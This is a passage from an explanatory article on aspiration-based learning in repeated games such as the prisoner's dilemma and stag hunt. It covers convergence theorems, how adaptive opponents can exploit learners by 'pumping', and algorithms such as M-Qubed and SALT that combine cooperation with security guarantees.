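The second equation gives *E* = *D* + 2, and putting this into the first gives *D* = 8 and *E* = 10. One-sided defection takes longer because the players can only leave it through mutual defection.

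A reward-maximising learner defects because defecting yields one point more whatever its partner does. An aspiration learner doesn't compare the two actions in this way. It may defect by chance and get 4, but its partner then gets 0, is unsatisfied, and soon defects as well. This has the same effect as a punishment, although neither player intends it as one.

### Why the aspiration should move slowly

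In practice the aspirations move during the search, so the players need enough time to try the various combinations of actions before their aspirations leave the helpful range. If a player received nothing, its aspiration would take 110 rounds to fall from 3 to below 1 with λ = 0.99, but only 11 rounds with λ = 0.9. A search that starts from mutual defection has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of lasting more than 110 rounds and a 24% chance of lasting more than 11.

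Crandall and Goodrich prove a general version of this point. As λ approaches 1, the time an aspiration takes to move by any given amount grows without limit. A λ close enough to 1 therefore makes it as likely as desired that the players will try every available combination of actions before their aspirations move that far. Their argument applies to any repeated matrix game, but some games contain traps that slow updating does not remove.

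With slow updating, it is safe to start with high aspirations. If both aspirations are above 4, no payoff satisfies either player, so both choose at random and average 2 per round. If both are between 3 and 4, the players average 1.75. Either way, the aspirations fall into the range from 1 to 3, where the search can end in cooperation. Starting low is riskier, because two players with aspirations of 0.5 who happen to defect together both receive 1, which more than satisfies them. Their aspirations then rise towards 1 but never pass it, so they defect forever.

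The opposite extreme is a player whose aspiration is simply its previous payoff, which corresponds to λ = 0. Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, cite a proof by Posch and colleagues (1999) that such players have difficulty cooperating. The running dilemma illustrates why. Suppose two of them always switch when unsatisfied, and one defects by mistake after a long spell of cooperation:

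| Round | A's move | B's move | Payoffs | Aspirations | Unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mistake) | D | C | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | B |
| 2 | D | D | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | A |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | A |
| 4 | D | D | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | B |
| 5 | D | C | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | B |

From here the pattern repeats. In the second round, A compares its 1 with the 4 it just got and is dissatisfied, while B compares its 1 with 0 and is content. They therefore never switch to cooperation together, and they average 1.5 per round instead of 3. Two Pavlov players, whose aspirations stay fixed, would be cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. Posch and colleagues also found that players whose aspirations move extremely slowly do cooperate, as long as the payoff for defecting on a cooperator isn't too large.

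Another way to slow the updating, used by Cho and Matsui (2005), is to set the aspiration to the average of all payoffs so far. The hundredth payoff then moves the aspiration by only 1% of the difference between that payoff and the previous aspiration. This is equivalent to raising λ towards 1 as play goes on, so the aspiration is easy to move at the start but stable in the long run.

### Trembles and the 1998 theorem

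So far, the outcome has depended on the players' initial aspirations. Karandikar and colleagues largely removed this dependence by adding trembles: in each round, there is a small probability that a random disturbance moves a player's aspiration up or down. They proved that if players update their aspirations slowly enough and tremble rarely enough, both cooperate most of the time in the long run.

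To see why trembles favour cooperation, take two S-algorithm players with the same λ who have settled on mutual defection, each with an aspiration of 1. If a tremble lowers one player's aspiration, both keep defecting, since a payoff of 1 still satisfies them. If it raises A's aspiration to 1.5, A is unsatisfied and eventually tries cooperating. A then gets 0 and B gets 4, which lifts B's aspiration above 1 (to 1.03 if λ is 0.99). When A goes back to defecting, both get 1, and neither is satisfied.

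The search that follows can end only in mutual cooperation. The two payoffs in a round never add up to less than 2, so once the aspirations add up to more than 2, updating alone cannot bring their sum back to 2. At least one player therefore always has an aspiration above 1 and rejects mutual defection. One-sided defection cannot last either, because the exploited player's aspiration never reaches 0.

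If the players have instead settled on cooperation, with aspirations of 3, a tremble that raises one aspiration to 3.5 also starts a search, in which that player tries defecting and its partner responds. This search, too, can only end in cooperation. Moving from cooperation to lasting defection takes at least two trembles close together, for instance one that starts a search and another that pulls an aspiration far down before the search ends. Moving from defection to cooperation takes only one. If trembles become ten times rarer, the players leave defection about ten times less often, but they leave cooperation about a hundred times less often. With very rare trembles, they therefore spend nearly all their time cooperating.

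In the S-algorithm, even a tiny shortfall makes a player choose at random, whereas in the 1998 model the probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall. Slow updating matters even more in the 1998 model, since two defectors may get used to a payoff of 1 before either tries anything else. Suppose the probability of switching is half the shortfall and both players defect with aspirations of 2. If λ is 0.5, their aspirations fall to 1.5, 1.25 and so on, and there is an 8% chance that neither ever switches. If λ is 0.99, that chance is practically zero.

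The theorem describes the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. Players who begin by settling on defection stay there until a tremble releases them. Rarer trembles make cooperation last longer, but they also lengthen this wait.

### When mutual defection persists

The result is less hopeful when random trembles affect the probabilities of players' actions instead of their aspirations. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) studied this case in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*. Their players hold their aspirations fixed for a long block of games, then adjust them according to the average payoff in that block. Within a block, the players learn as in Bush and Mosteller's model, by changing the probabilities of their actions.

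They studied pure steady states, in which each player always takes the same action and its aspiration equals its payoff. They proved that every such state is individually rational and is either Pareto-efficient or a "protected" Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Conversely, any Pareto-efficient pair of actions that gives both players more than their security level is a steady state, and so is any protected equilibrium in which either player would strictly lose by deviating alone. The players reach each of these states from a substantial range of initial aspirations.

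The related paper *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) also uses the term "protected". It defines a protected equilibrium as one in which a player that deviates alone lowers its own payoff and cannot lower the other player's. Mutual defection in the running dilemma fits this definition, because a player that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0 while its partner rises from 1 to 4. Mutual cooperation is also a steady state, because it is Pareto-efficient and gives both players more than their security level of 1.

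With aspirations fixed at 1, two defectors return to defection after any small disturbance. If one of them tries cooperating, it gets 0, falls short of its aspiration and becomes less likely to cooperate again. Its partner gets 4 and becomes even more likely to defect. In the 1998 theorem, a tremble could upset defection because it raised a player's aspiration, and the partner's aspiration then rose in response to its unexpected 4. Neither can happen when aspirations stay fixed within a block. The two results are therefore compatible, since occasional increases in aspirations end mutual defection even though occasional experiments with actions don't.

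Mutual cooperation also survives when a player experiments with defection. Bendor and colleagues explained in 1994 that players with aspirations near 3 recover from a defection much as two Pavlov players do, but they return to cooperation gradually instead of switching at once.

Small changes in the payoffs can determine whether an inefficient equilibrium is protected. In the stag hunt described earlier, two hare hunters get 2 each. If one goes after the stag alone, the other gets 3, so the deviation doesn't hurt the other hunter and hunting hares can persist. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) uses a stag hunt in which the worse equilibrium pays 3 each, and a player whose partner abandons it gets only 2. That equilibrium is neither protected nor efficient, so the 2001 theorem rules it out as a steady state. Competition between sellers is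 similar, because a firm that cuts its price or expands its output hurts its rival. Bendor and colleagues found that in standard models of such markets, the only stable pure outcomes involve maximal collusion.

Steady states are individually rational. To see why, suppose a player has settled at a payoff below its security level, such as the lone cooperator's 0, and its aspiration is also 0. Any disturbance that leads it to defect brings it at least 1, which exceeds its aspiration and encourages it to defect again. Such players can therefore get stuck at their security level, but they do not settle below it. This result covers only where two such learners settle when they play each other, so it does not guarantee either player its security level in every round or against every opponent.

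### Fixed aspirations and weak responses

A player can also keep its aspiration fixed. In the running dilemma, a level of 2 works well between two such players, because mutual cooperation meets it and mutual defection does not. Whoever sets the level has to know the payoffs, however. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, mutual defection would yield 10 and satisfy a player with an aspiration of 2. Against a constant defector, a player that insists on 2 is never satisfied and, like Pavlov, averages only 0.5 per round. If the aspiration can move, it eventually falls until the player accepts a payoff of 1 and settles on defection, although a cleverer opponent can still exploit the player.

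Making the aspiration adaptive does not guarantee cooperation either. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied Bush-Mosteller learners in 2002 and found that a fixed aspiration could produce mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With an adaptive one, cooperation was much less common. Masuda and Nakamura argue that these learners reacted too weakly to each payoff, and propose a stronger reaction. Their learner turns each payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

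stimulus = tanh[β × (payoff − aspiration)]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, and β sets how strongly the player reacts. A positive stimulus *s* raises the probability of the last action by a fraction *s* of its distance from 1. A negative stimulus lowers that probability by a fraction |*s*| of its current value. Suppose a player with an aspiration of 2 cooperates with probability 0.5, and its partner defects. If β is 3, the stimulus is almost exactly −1, and the probability of cooperating drops to nearly 0. If β is 0.3, the stimulus is −0.54, and the probability drops only to 0.23.

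In simulated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learners cooperated reliably only if β was above about 2.7, which makes their choices almost deterministic. This is probably because two players disappointed by defection need to switch at the same time, which rarely happens when reactions are weak. With strong reactions, cooperation reached a high level within 100 rounds. Cooperation declined somewhat but did not collapse when each player took the wrong action 10% of the time.

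The aspiration had to move at a moderate speed. In a family of games that varied the benefit of cooperating, the learners did about equally well for values of λ down to roughly 0.75. Below that, the aspiration updated faster and cooperation declined. But if λ was above 0.97, the aspiration did not have time to settle within 1,000 rounds, and the result depended heavily on where it started. The 1998 theorem, which requires slow updating, avoids this problem only because its players have unlimited time.

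Masuda and Nakamura also tested learners with λ = 0.7 and β = 3 against other kinds of players:

- Against a constant defector, the learner rarely cooperated and earned about 1 per round, its security level.
- Against a constant cooperator, it earned more than 4.5 out of a possible 5, so it exploits a partner that lets it.
- Against tit-for-tat, it cooperated about half the time and earned about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have paid 3.
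- Against a similar learner with weak reactions, it cooperated little, but also avoided exploitation.

Masuda and Nakamura ran evolutionary simulations in which successful players replaced less successful ones. They started with 25 learners among more than 2,500 players whose fixed strategies depended on the last round. The learners took over in both of the runs they present. This is encouraging evidence about how the learners do with unfamiliar partners, which the experiments with pricing algorithms did not provide. But the fixed strategies did not adapt during a match, so the simulations provide little evidence about opponents that learn to take advantage of an aspiration learner.

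### Changing partners

All of these results depend on the same two players meeting repeatedly. A player that defects makes its partner unsatisfied and soon suffers the consequences itself, whereas in a large population where everyone meets a new partner each time, someone else suffers the consequences.

*Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) models a population whose members share one aspiration level, which follows a statistic such as the average payoff. Players whose payoffs fall below this level may switch actions, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. If the players are responsive enough, a constant share of the population, always less than half, cooperates in the long run.

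The running dilemma shows where this limit comes from. Suppose that a share *x* of the population cooperates. The average payoff, and hence the aspiration, is then 1 + 2*x*, which lies between 1 and 3. Two groups are unsatisfied:

- Cooperators who met a defector make up *x*(1 − *x*) of the population. They got 0, so they fall short by 1 + 2*x*.
- Defectors who met a defector make up (1 − *x*)² of the population. They got 1, so they fall short by only 2*x*.

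For the share of cooperators to stay constant, equal numbers must switch in each direction. The exploited cooperators have the larger shortfall and are more likely to switch, so there must be fewer of them than of the disappointed defectors. That requires *x* to be smaller than 1 − *x*, and therefore less than half. If the probability of switching is proportional to the shortfall, the balance is

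*x*(1 + 2*x*) = (1 − *x*) × 2*x*

which gives *x* = ¼. A quarter of the population cooperates, and the average payoff is 1.5. This is above the security level of 1, but half of what the same rule can achieve between two fixed partners. The exploited cooperators also earn nothing in the rounds in which they meet a defector.

### More players and more actions

With more players or more actions, the search takes longer because there are more combinations to try. Stimpson and Goodrich tested this in a game in which each of *N* players has *M* units to divide between itself and the group. If *k* is the value of a unit kept, the payoff is

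payoff = (total contributions / *N* − *k* × own contribution) / (*M*(1 − *k*))

where *k* lies between 1/*N* and 1. Each unit a player contributes costs it *k* and returns only 1/*N* to it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone does so, each gets 0, whereas if everyone contributes everything, each gets 1. With two players and one unit each, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

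Two S-algorithm players with λ = 0.99 and high initial aspirations did very well in this game when they had few actions to choose from, averaging close to 1. The average fell as *M* grew, mainly because the players settled on outcomes near full cooperation before they found full cooperation itself. The decline was much steeper in larger groups. With ten players and moderate *M*, the average approached 0.5, what players would get by choosing at random.

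A calculation suggests why. If all *N* players are unsatisfied and each has *M* units, the chance that everyone contributes everything in the next round is 1/(*M* + 1)^*N*. For two players with one unit each, that is 1 in 4. For ten such players it is 1 in 1,024, and if each has three units it is about 1 in a million. Before that happens, aspirations have usually fallen a long way and the players accept worse outcomes. Updating aspirations more slowly would give the players more time, but the time they need grows exponentially with the size of the group. Q-learners did no better in the same game. They nearly always settled on contributing nothing, with only occasional mutual cooperation.

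The theory also becomes harder with more players. Chasparis and colleagues corrected the 1998 model and extended it to any number of players and actions. They proved that when trembles are very rare, the players spend almost all their time in states where each player repeats one action and expects exactly the payoff it brings. They also identified these states for a class of games they call coordination games. In these games, slowing the updating enough can bring the share of time that players choose an efficient outcome as close to 100% as desired.

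One example is a network in which each node pays for its links and benefits from every other node whose messages can reach it. The best arrangement for three nodes is a ring, in which each pays for a single link and receives messages from both of the others. Another example is a radio channel shared by several devices, where a message gets through only if its sender uses more power than anyone else. An efficient outcome could still let one device win every time, but if the game treats all players alike, aspiration learning also leads them to succeed equally often in the long run.

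In a coordination game, the desirable outcomes must be at least as good for every player as all the other outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because a lone defector gets more than it would from mutual cooperation. The strong result for many players therefore applies to games in which the players' interests largely agree, not to those in which each is tempted to exploit the rest.

The basic rule works poorly when payoffs are noisy. A player that has settled on a good action has an aspiration close to that action's average payoff. If the payoff varies a little from round to round, it falls below the aspiration about half the time, and the player keeps abandoning an action that works. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, avoids this by having each player adjust its action probabilities gradually and its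 aspiration even more slowly. He proves that in all games with positive payoffs, however many players there are, the players again spend nearly all their time repeating one action each when trembles are rare.

The theorem leaves open which actions those are, and there is reason to doubt that they would be cooperative in a dilemma. In this algorithm, every payoff makes the action that produced it more likely, though a disappointing payoff has a smaller effect. Two defectors with high aspirations would therefore become more inclined to defect, whereas Bush-Mosteller learners would become less so. The stated aim of the research is to reach a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only one is mutual defection. An aspiration level favours cooperation when disappointment makes players less likely to repeat an action, and this algorithm drops that feature to gain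 stability under noise.

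## What happens when payoffs fall below the security level?

When an aspiration learner's payoffs drop, it tries other actions and gradually lowers its aspiration. Against an opponent that never changes its action, this usually brings the learner back to its security level, provided its aspiration starts high enough and changes slowly. But an adaptive opponent can use the same process to keep the learner below that level. Q-learners and no-regret learners respond to losses differently from aspiration learners, and both are harder to keep below their security levels.

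### An opponent that never changes

Suppose an S-algorithm player starts the running dilemma with an aspiration of 3 and λ = 0.99, and its partner always defects. The player gets 1 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Both payoffs are below its aspiration, so it chooses at random and averages 0.5, half its security level. Its aspiration takes about 160 rounds to fall to 1. By then it has earned about 80 points less than if it had always defected, which hardly matters in a long enough game. The next time it defects, the payoff of 1 meets its aspiration, and it defects from then on. It can't settle on cooperating, because its aspiration never falls to 0.

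With more than two actions, it can settle on the wrong one. In Stimpson and Goodrich's contribution game, a player whose partners contribute nothing gets 0 if it also contributes nothing, and a negative payoff that grows with its contribution otherwise. If its aspiration falls too far before it happens to try contributing nothing, it may contribute one unit forever. Stimpson and Goodrich calculated a minimum for the number of rounds, *T*, in which contributing nothing is the only satisfactory action. If each player has *M* units,

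*T* ≥ log_λ[(*M* − 1)/*M*] − 1

Each random choice has a 1/(*M* + 1) chance of being the right one, so the learner finds it in time with a probability of at least 1 − (*M*/(*M* + 1))^*T*. For *M* = 10, this lower bound is only about 60% if λ is 0.99, but more than 99.99% if λ is 0.999. With the higher λ, the learner takes about ten times as long to settle.

In 2008, Crandall and Goodrich proved a similar lemma for all matrix games. If the learner settles on an action, raising λ makes it as likely as desired that this action pays at least the learner's pure security level. The lemma has two conditions:

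- The other players always play the same pure strategies.
- The learner's initial aspiration is at or above its security level.

While the aspiration is above the security level, only actions that pay more than that level can satisfy the learner. Once the aspiration falls below it, the maximin action (the one with the best guaranteed payoff) is also good enough, and a learner with *n* actions has a 1/*n* chance of picking it in each round. Worse actions become satisfactory only after the aspiration has fallen further, which takes more rounds when updating is slow. In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich (2004) showed that the aspiration moves by at most (1 − λ) × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) in one round.

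The condition on the initial aspiration is necessary because a learner whose aspiration starts too low may immediately accept a bad payoff. In the running dilemma, a learner with an aspiration of 0 that starts by cooperating with a constant defector is satisfied with its payoff of 0 and keeps cooperating forever. The condition on the other players ensures that an action that satisfies the learner once will continue to satisfy it.

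Stimpson and Goodrich thought that even a clever opponent would have trouble exploiting the learner, because if the opponent cooperated for a while and then defected, the learner would lower its aspiration until it defected too. They acknowledged that a coalition of clever opponents might manipulate the learner, and Crandall and Goodrich later showed that a single opponent can.

### Pumping

Crandall and Goodrich call the method pumping, and illustrate it with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The table gives the payoffs to the learner, who chooses the row:

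| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | −9 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

The learner's security level is 2, which it gets by always playing B. Suppose the opponent can see the learner's aspiration and its next action. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. While the learner's aspiration is above 2, the opponent plays b. B pays only 2, so the learner is unsatisfied and chooses at random. Whenever it picks A, it gets −9.
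2. These losses pull the aspiration below 2. The next time the learner plays B, it is satisfied and stays with B.
3. The opponent switches to a, so B now pays 3, and the aspiration climbs back above 2.
4. The opponent returns to b. B pays 2 again, which no longer satisfies the learner, and the search restarts.

The cycle occurs because the learner's aspiration gives the most weight to recent payoffs, so a few good rounds can raise it above any payoff the learner can sustain.

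How much the learner loses depends on λ. Suppose it tries A once per cycle before returning to B. If λ is 0.5, a payoff of −9 lowers its aspiration from 2.1 to about −3.5, but three payoffs of 3 are enough to raise it above 2. Each cycle then yields −9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 0.4. If λ is 0.99, the opponent has to give the learner 3 ten or eleven times to make up for each −9, and the learner averages about 1.95.

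In each round, the aspiration changes by (1 − λ) × (payoff − aspiration). Over a full cycle these changes cancel out, so the learner's average payoff equals its average aspiration. When λ is close to 1, the aspiration changes slowly and doesn't fall far below 2, so the average payoff also stays close to 2. In Crandall and Goodrich's simulations of this game, average payoffs likewise approach 2 as λ approaches 1.

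### Permanent losses

In other games, pumping can leave the learner with a permanent loss. Crandall and Goodrich's second example has three actions for the learner:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −9 | 4 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 1.8 | 1 |

B guarantees 2, while C guarantees only 1. Suppose pumping pulls the learner's aspiration down to 1.8 before it returns to B. If it now plays C while the opponent plays a, it gets 1.8 and is satisfied. The opponent can stop pumping and simply keep playing a. The learner stays with C forever and gets 0.2 less per round than B guarantees. (If the opponent tried to take more by playing b, C would pay only 1 and the learner would start searching again.)

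Slow updating makes this less likely. If the aspiration starts at 2, two payoffs of −9 in a row push it below 1.8 when λ is 0.99, but it takes 19 when λ is 0.999. However, every cycle of pumping gives the opponent another chance, so even a very unlikely slip becomes almost certain over enough cycles.

Real opponents rarely know a learner's next action, so Crandall and Goodrich also tested the learner in this game against WoLF-PHC, a learning algorithm that needs to observe only its own payoffs. WoLF-PHC estimates the value of each action and gradually shifts its probabilities towards the best one, taking smaller steps when it is doing well than when it is doing badly. Over 100,000 rounds, WoLF-PHC learned to exploit the aspiration learner when λ was 0.99, but the aspiration learner averaged more than 2 when λ was 0.999.

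WoLF-PHC learned to mix a and b, which prevented the aspiration learner from settling. Action b sometimes gave a payoff of 3, which could raise the aspiration above 2, and the next payoff of 2 then fell below it. Noisy payoffs can unsettle the learner in the same way, but Crandall and Goodrich assumed noiseless payoffs.

The good result at λ = 0.999 may not hold in other settings, because it comes from one game and one set of WoLF-PHC parameters. Crandall and Goodrich point out that WoLF-PHC might exploit the slower learner too if it adjusted its own learning parameters.

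However, typical losses to other learners seem to be small. Crandall and Goodrich generated 50 random zero-sum games with five actions per player and payoffs between −8 and 8. With λ between 0.95 and 0.99, the aspiration learner on average lost slightly to WoLF-PHC and to Exp3, a no-regret learner, and beat a Q-learner. Its average payoffs were closer to its mixed security level than to its lower pure security level.

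### How a Q-learner responds to losses

Unlike an aspiration learner, a Q-learner records which action caused a loss, because it keeps a separate entry for each action. In the two-action game, when a stateless Q-learner (one with no memory of earlier rounds) plays A and receives −9, its entry for A falls but its entry for B stays at about 2 or more. If A's entry is now lower than B's, the learner goes straight back to B. The opponent can then make A attractive again only by giving the learner a payoff of 4 when it happens to explore A.

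This gives the Q-learner some protection even against an adaptive opponent. If the learning rate is constant and we leave out the future-reward term, which is the same for every action here, the learner's long-run average payoff equals the average of the entries for the actions it took, just as an aspiration learner's average payoff equals its average aspiration. The maximin action never yields less than the pure security level, so once the learner has tried it often enough, that action's entry is roughly at or above that level. When the learner isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest entry, so only exploration can bring its long-run average below its pure security level.

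Exploration can still lower the learner's payoff. If the learner picks at random in 10% of rounds, it plays A in at least 5% of them. An opponent that always answers A with b holds the learner's average payoff to 1.45 instead of 2.

A Q-learner can also end up with almost none of the gain from cooperation. In the running dilemma, suppose its entry for defecting is 1 and its entry for cooperating is slightly higher. An opponent that cooperates in slightly more than a third of rounds can keep the entry for cooperating above 1. With a small learning rate and no exploration, the learner keeps cooperating and averages barely more than 1, while its opponent averages almost 3.7.

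*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) shows how an opponent can find such a plan. The opponent knows the payoffs and the learning algorithm and observes every action, so it can reconstruct the learner's entries exactly. It then computes how to steer those entries for its own greatest long-run benefit. In a prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. Replacing one of them with the strategic opponent reduced cooperation to 60% and raised that player's score from 0.104 to 0.205. In a zero-sum game with four actions each, its score rose from 0.447 to 0.534, at the Q-learner's expense. But when three players had the same interests, one strategic player helped the learners too, raising everyone's average from 0.159 to 0.240.

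The protection also covers only the pure security level, which can be well below the mixed one. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest entry is predictable, so an opponent that knows its entries can beat it in every round of matching pennies. WoLF-PHC can randomise, but it changes its probabilities slowly. *Playing is believing*, by Chang and Kaelbling, describes a player that exploits this slowness by a method called "bluff and bash". The player uses a decoy strategy until its opponent has adapted, then switches at once to a strategy that beats the opponent's new one. In matching pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, it gained about 0.08 per round against WoLF-PHC, compared with 0 for equilibrium play.

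### How a no-regret learner responds to losses

Exp3 avoids this weakness by keeping a weight for each action and choosing at random, favouring actions with higher weights. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about how the payoffs arise. It proves that in an unknown repeated matrix game, the amount by which Exp3's average payoff can fall below the mixed security level shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. An opponent that can't see the learner's random choices in advance can therefore push the learner's average payoff below that level for a while, but can't keep it there.

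However, the opponent may still get most of the benefit. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) cites a proof by Deng and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can secure at least its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would get if it committed to a strategy first and the other player then chose its best reply. In the version of chicken described earlier, a driver who commits to never swerving gets 3.5. The learner learns to swerve almost every time and gets 2, its security level, although both would get 3 if both swerved.

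### How quickly should an aspiration fall?

Slow updating limits the damage from pumping, but it leads to large losses when a partner refuses to cooperate. An example is a stag hunt in which hunting the stag together yields 4 each, hunting hares yields 2 or 3, and hunting the stag alone yields −5.

Suppose an aspiration learner starts with an aspiration of 4 and its partner always hunts hares. The learner chooses at random until its aspiration falls to 2, low enough for the payoff from hares to meet it. This takes about 45 rounds if λ is 0.99 and four or five if λ is 0.9. The learner ends up about 160 points behind a player that hunted hares from the start if λ is 0.99, and about 15 points behind if λ is 0.9.

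The fast learner's advantage becomes a drawback if the partner is a similar learner whose aspiration also starts at 4. While both aspirations are above 3, only a joint stag hunt satisfies either player, and the chance of one is one in four each round. If λ is 0.9, their aspirations fall below 3 after about three unsuccessful rounds, and the chance of a joint stag hunt by then is only about 58%. If λ is 0.99, they have nearly 30 rounds and almost always succeed. The faster pair may still hunt stag together later, but after a few more rounds their aspirations reach 2 and they can settle for hares.

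## Can a learner guarantee its security level and still cooperate?

A learner can find out whether its partner will cooperate only by cooperating itself, and it may lose points by doing so. In the running dilemma, it loses one point each time it cooperates and its partner defects, because it gets 0 instead of the 1 it could have had by defecting. A learner that never risked this loss would have to defect in every round, and two such learners would never discover that they could earn 3 each.

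But security concerns the long-run average, where the effect of a loss that stops growing shrinks toward zero. A hundred unanswered offers lower a learner's average payoff by 0.1 points over 1,000 rounds, but by only 0.001 over 100,000. A learner can therefore test its partner and still guarantee its security level, as long as something limits its total loss. Researchers have built several such learners, which differ in what they need to know and how long they take.

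No learner can guarantee the best possible result against everyone. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, give the example of two partners who both start by cooperating. One defects forever once the learner has defected, and the other does so once the learner has cooperated. Whatever the learner plays first will make one of them defect forever, and it can't know beforehand which one it is facing. It can still guarantee itself 1 per round with either.

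### A fixed budget for losses

Crandall and Goodrich gave their learner, M-Qubed (short for "max or minimax Q-learning"), an explicit limit on its losses. M-Qubed keeps a Q-table and a record of the last round, and can compute its maximin strategy from its payoff table, even when that strategy is mixed.

M-Qubed cooperates because it starts with optimistic value estimates. It scales its payoffs to between 0 and 1 and starts every estimate at 1/(1 − γ), the value of getting the best payoff forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, that is 20. In the running dilemma with all payoffs divided by 4, mutual defection forever is worth 5 and mutual cooperation forever is worth 15. The estimates fall with experience, but those for actions that lead to lasting cooperation stop at about 15. The learner therefore tries play that could earn high payoffs first and settles for less only when that fails,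 much like an aspiration learner that starts with a high aspiration.

Its security comes from two rules. M-Qubed plays the action with the highest entry only if that entry exceeds *v*/(1 − γ), where *v* is its security level. Otherwise it plays its maximin strategy. Since the entries can be wrong, it also keeps an account of its losses:

loss = max(0, *t* × (security level − average payoff over *t* rounds))

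The designer chooses a tolerance *L* for this loss. A cautious rule takes over with probability (loss/*L*)^10, which is about 0.1% when the loss is half of *L* and 35% when it is 90% of *L*. If the loss reaches *L*, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy in every later round, whatever its table contains.

The proof of security has two cases:

- If the loss never reaches *L*, the learner's total payoff is always less than *L* short of what its security level would have yielded.
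- If the loss does reach *L*, the round that takes it there can overshoot by at most *v*, because no payoff is below 0. From then on, the maximin strategy earns at least *v* per round on average, so the expected loss stops growing.

In both cases,

expected average payoff ≥ *v* − (*L* + *v*)/*t*

and the last term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds *t* grows.

A larger tolerance gives the learner more time to find cooperation but delays its protection. In games with two actions per player, Crandall and Goodrich's formula sets *L* between 200 and 400. A lone cooperator in the scaled dilemma loses 0.25 per round, so M-Qubed could keep cooperating with a defector for at least 800 rounds before reaching the limit. Over 300,000 rounds, a loss of 400 averages about 0.001 per round, but with five actions per player the formula allows a loss of up to 6,250, or about 0.02 per round.

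To test the guarantee, Crandall and Goodrich had M-Qubed play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probabilities of M-Qubed's next move, though not the move itself. A win was worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so the security level was 0.5. M-Qubed lost nearly every round at first, but its payoffs rose as its caution took effect, and after about 3,500 rounds it was averaging 0.5 per round. A version without the maximin strategy kept losing. Another version, with the maximin strategy but no loss account, usually played safe but sometimes overestimated one of its pure actions, which the opponent exploited.

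### M-Qubed against copies and strangers

Crandall and Goodrich had M-Qubed play copies of itself for 300,000 rounds in ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In nine of them, its level of compromise was close to 1, the score for the Nash bargaining solution. In the tenth game, only one player can score at a time, and the two do best by taking turns. The copies failed to learn to take turns reliably with a memory of one round, but succeeded with a longer memory.

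In self-play, M-Qubed did clearly worse when Crandall and Goodrich replaced its optimistic starting values with random ones, but removing its maximin strategy made no noticeable difference. So M-Qubed's cooperation and its security come from separate parts of the design, and the maximin safeguard does little harm as long as the tolerance leaves enough time for the search.

M-Qubed also played in tournaments with 16 other published learning algorithms. In each of 12 games, every algorithm played every other one and itself for 300,000 rounds. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that also remembered the last round but started from random values, came second with 0.600. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 0.2, the security level, and mutual cooperation gives 0.6. M-Qubed won that tournament with an average of 0.301, only about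 a quarter of the way from the security level to the cooperative payoff, probably because many of its opponents learn to defect whatever it does. It did worst in two games that reward a player for insisting on its favourite outcome, finishing tenth and eleventh.

In a second set of tournaments, algorithms that earned more than average increased their share of a population over many generations. An algorithm had to do well against other successful ones, because the rest died out. M-Qubed took over the whole population in randomly generated games of conflicting interest. In random games of pure conflict, its share grew at first because it exploited weak learners, but it died out after they did. Each remaining algorithm could inflict a small loss on it, up to its tolerance, and it no longer had gains to offset these losses.

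A security guarantee helps little in a population without exploiters. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plain S-algorithm ended up with 98.6% of the population and M-Qubed with 1.4%, although only M-Qubed has such a guarantee.

Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich's *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* adapts M-Qubed to settings where a player can't see what the others do. The resulting learner, R-lopars, uses its own last action and payoff as its state. Because it can't work out its payoff table, it doesn't use the maximin strategy and so loses the security guarantee. In a tournament with ten other algorithms, it came within 0.001 of first place in the prisoner's dilemma, and it took over the whole population in the evolutionary version. These results also suggest that optimism and memory are what make this kind of learner cooperate.

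### Learning when to play safe

A player that can't see the others' actions can still have a guarantee, though a weaker one. Crandall and Goodrich achieved this by modifying the S-algorithm. Their version, SALT (S-algorithm with Learned Trembles), occasionally resets its aspiration level and learns from experience where to reset it:

1. SALT first plays at random for a while to estimate its highest payoff and the worst payoff of each action. It then sets its aspiration slightly above the highest payoff and follows the S-algorithm.
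2. At each reset, it notes the average payoff it has earned since the previous one. It uses these records to estimate how well each aspiration level pays.
3. It draws a new aspiration at random, favouring levels with high estimates. The candidates are its security level and anything from about its current aspiration up to its highest payoff.
4. If the new aspiration is at or below its security level, it plays its maximin action until the next reset. Otherwise it continues with the S-algorithm.

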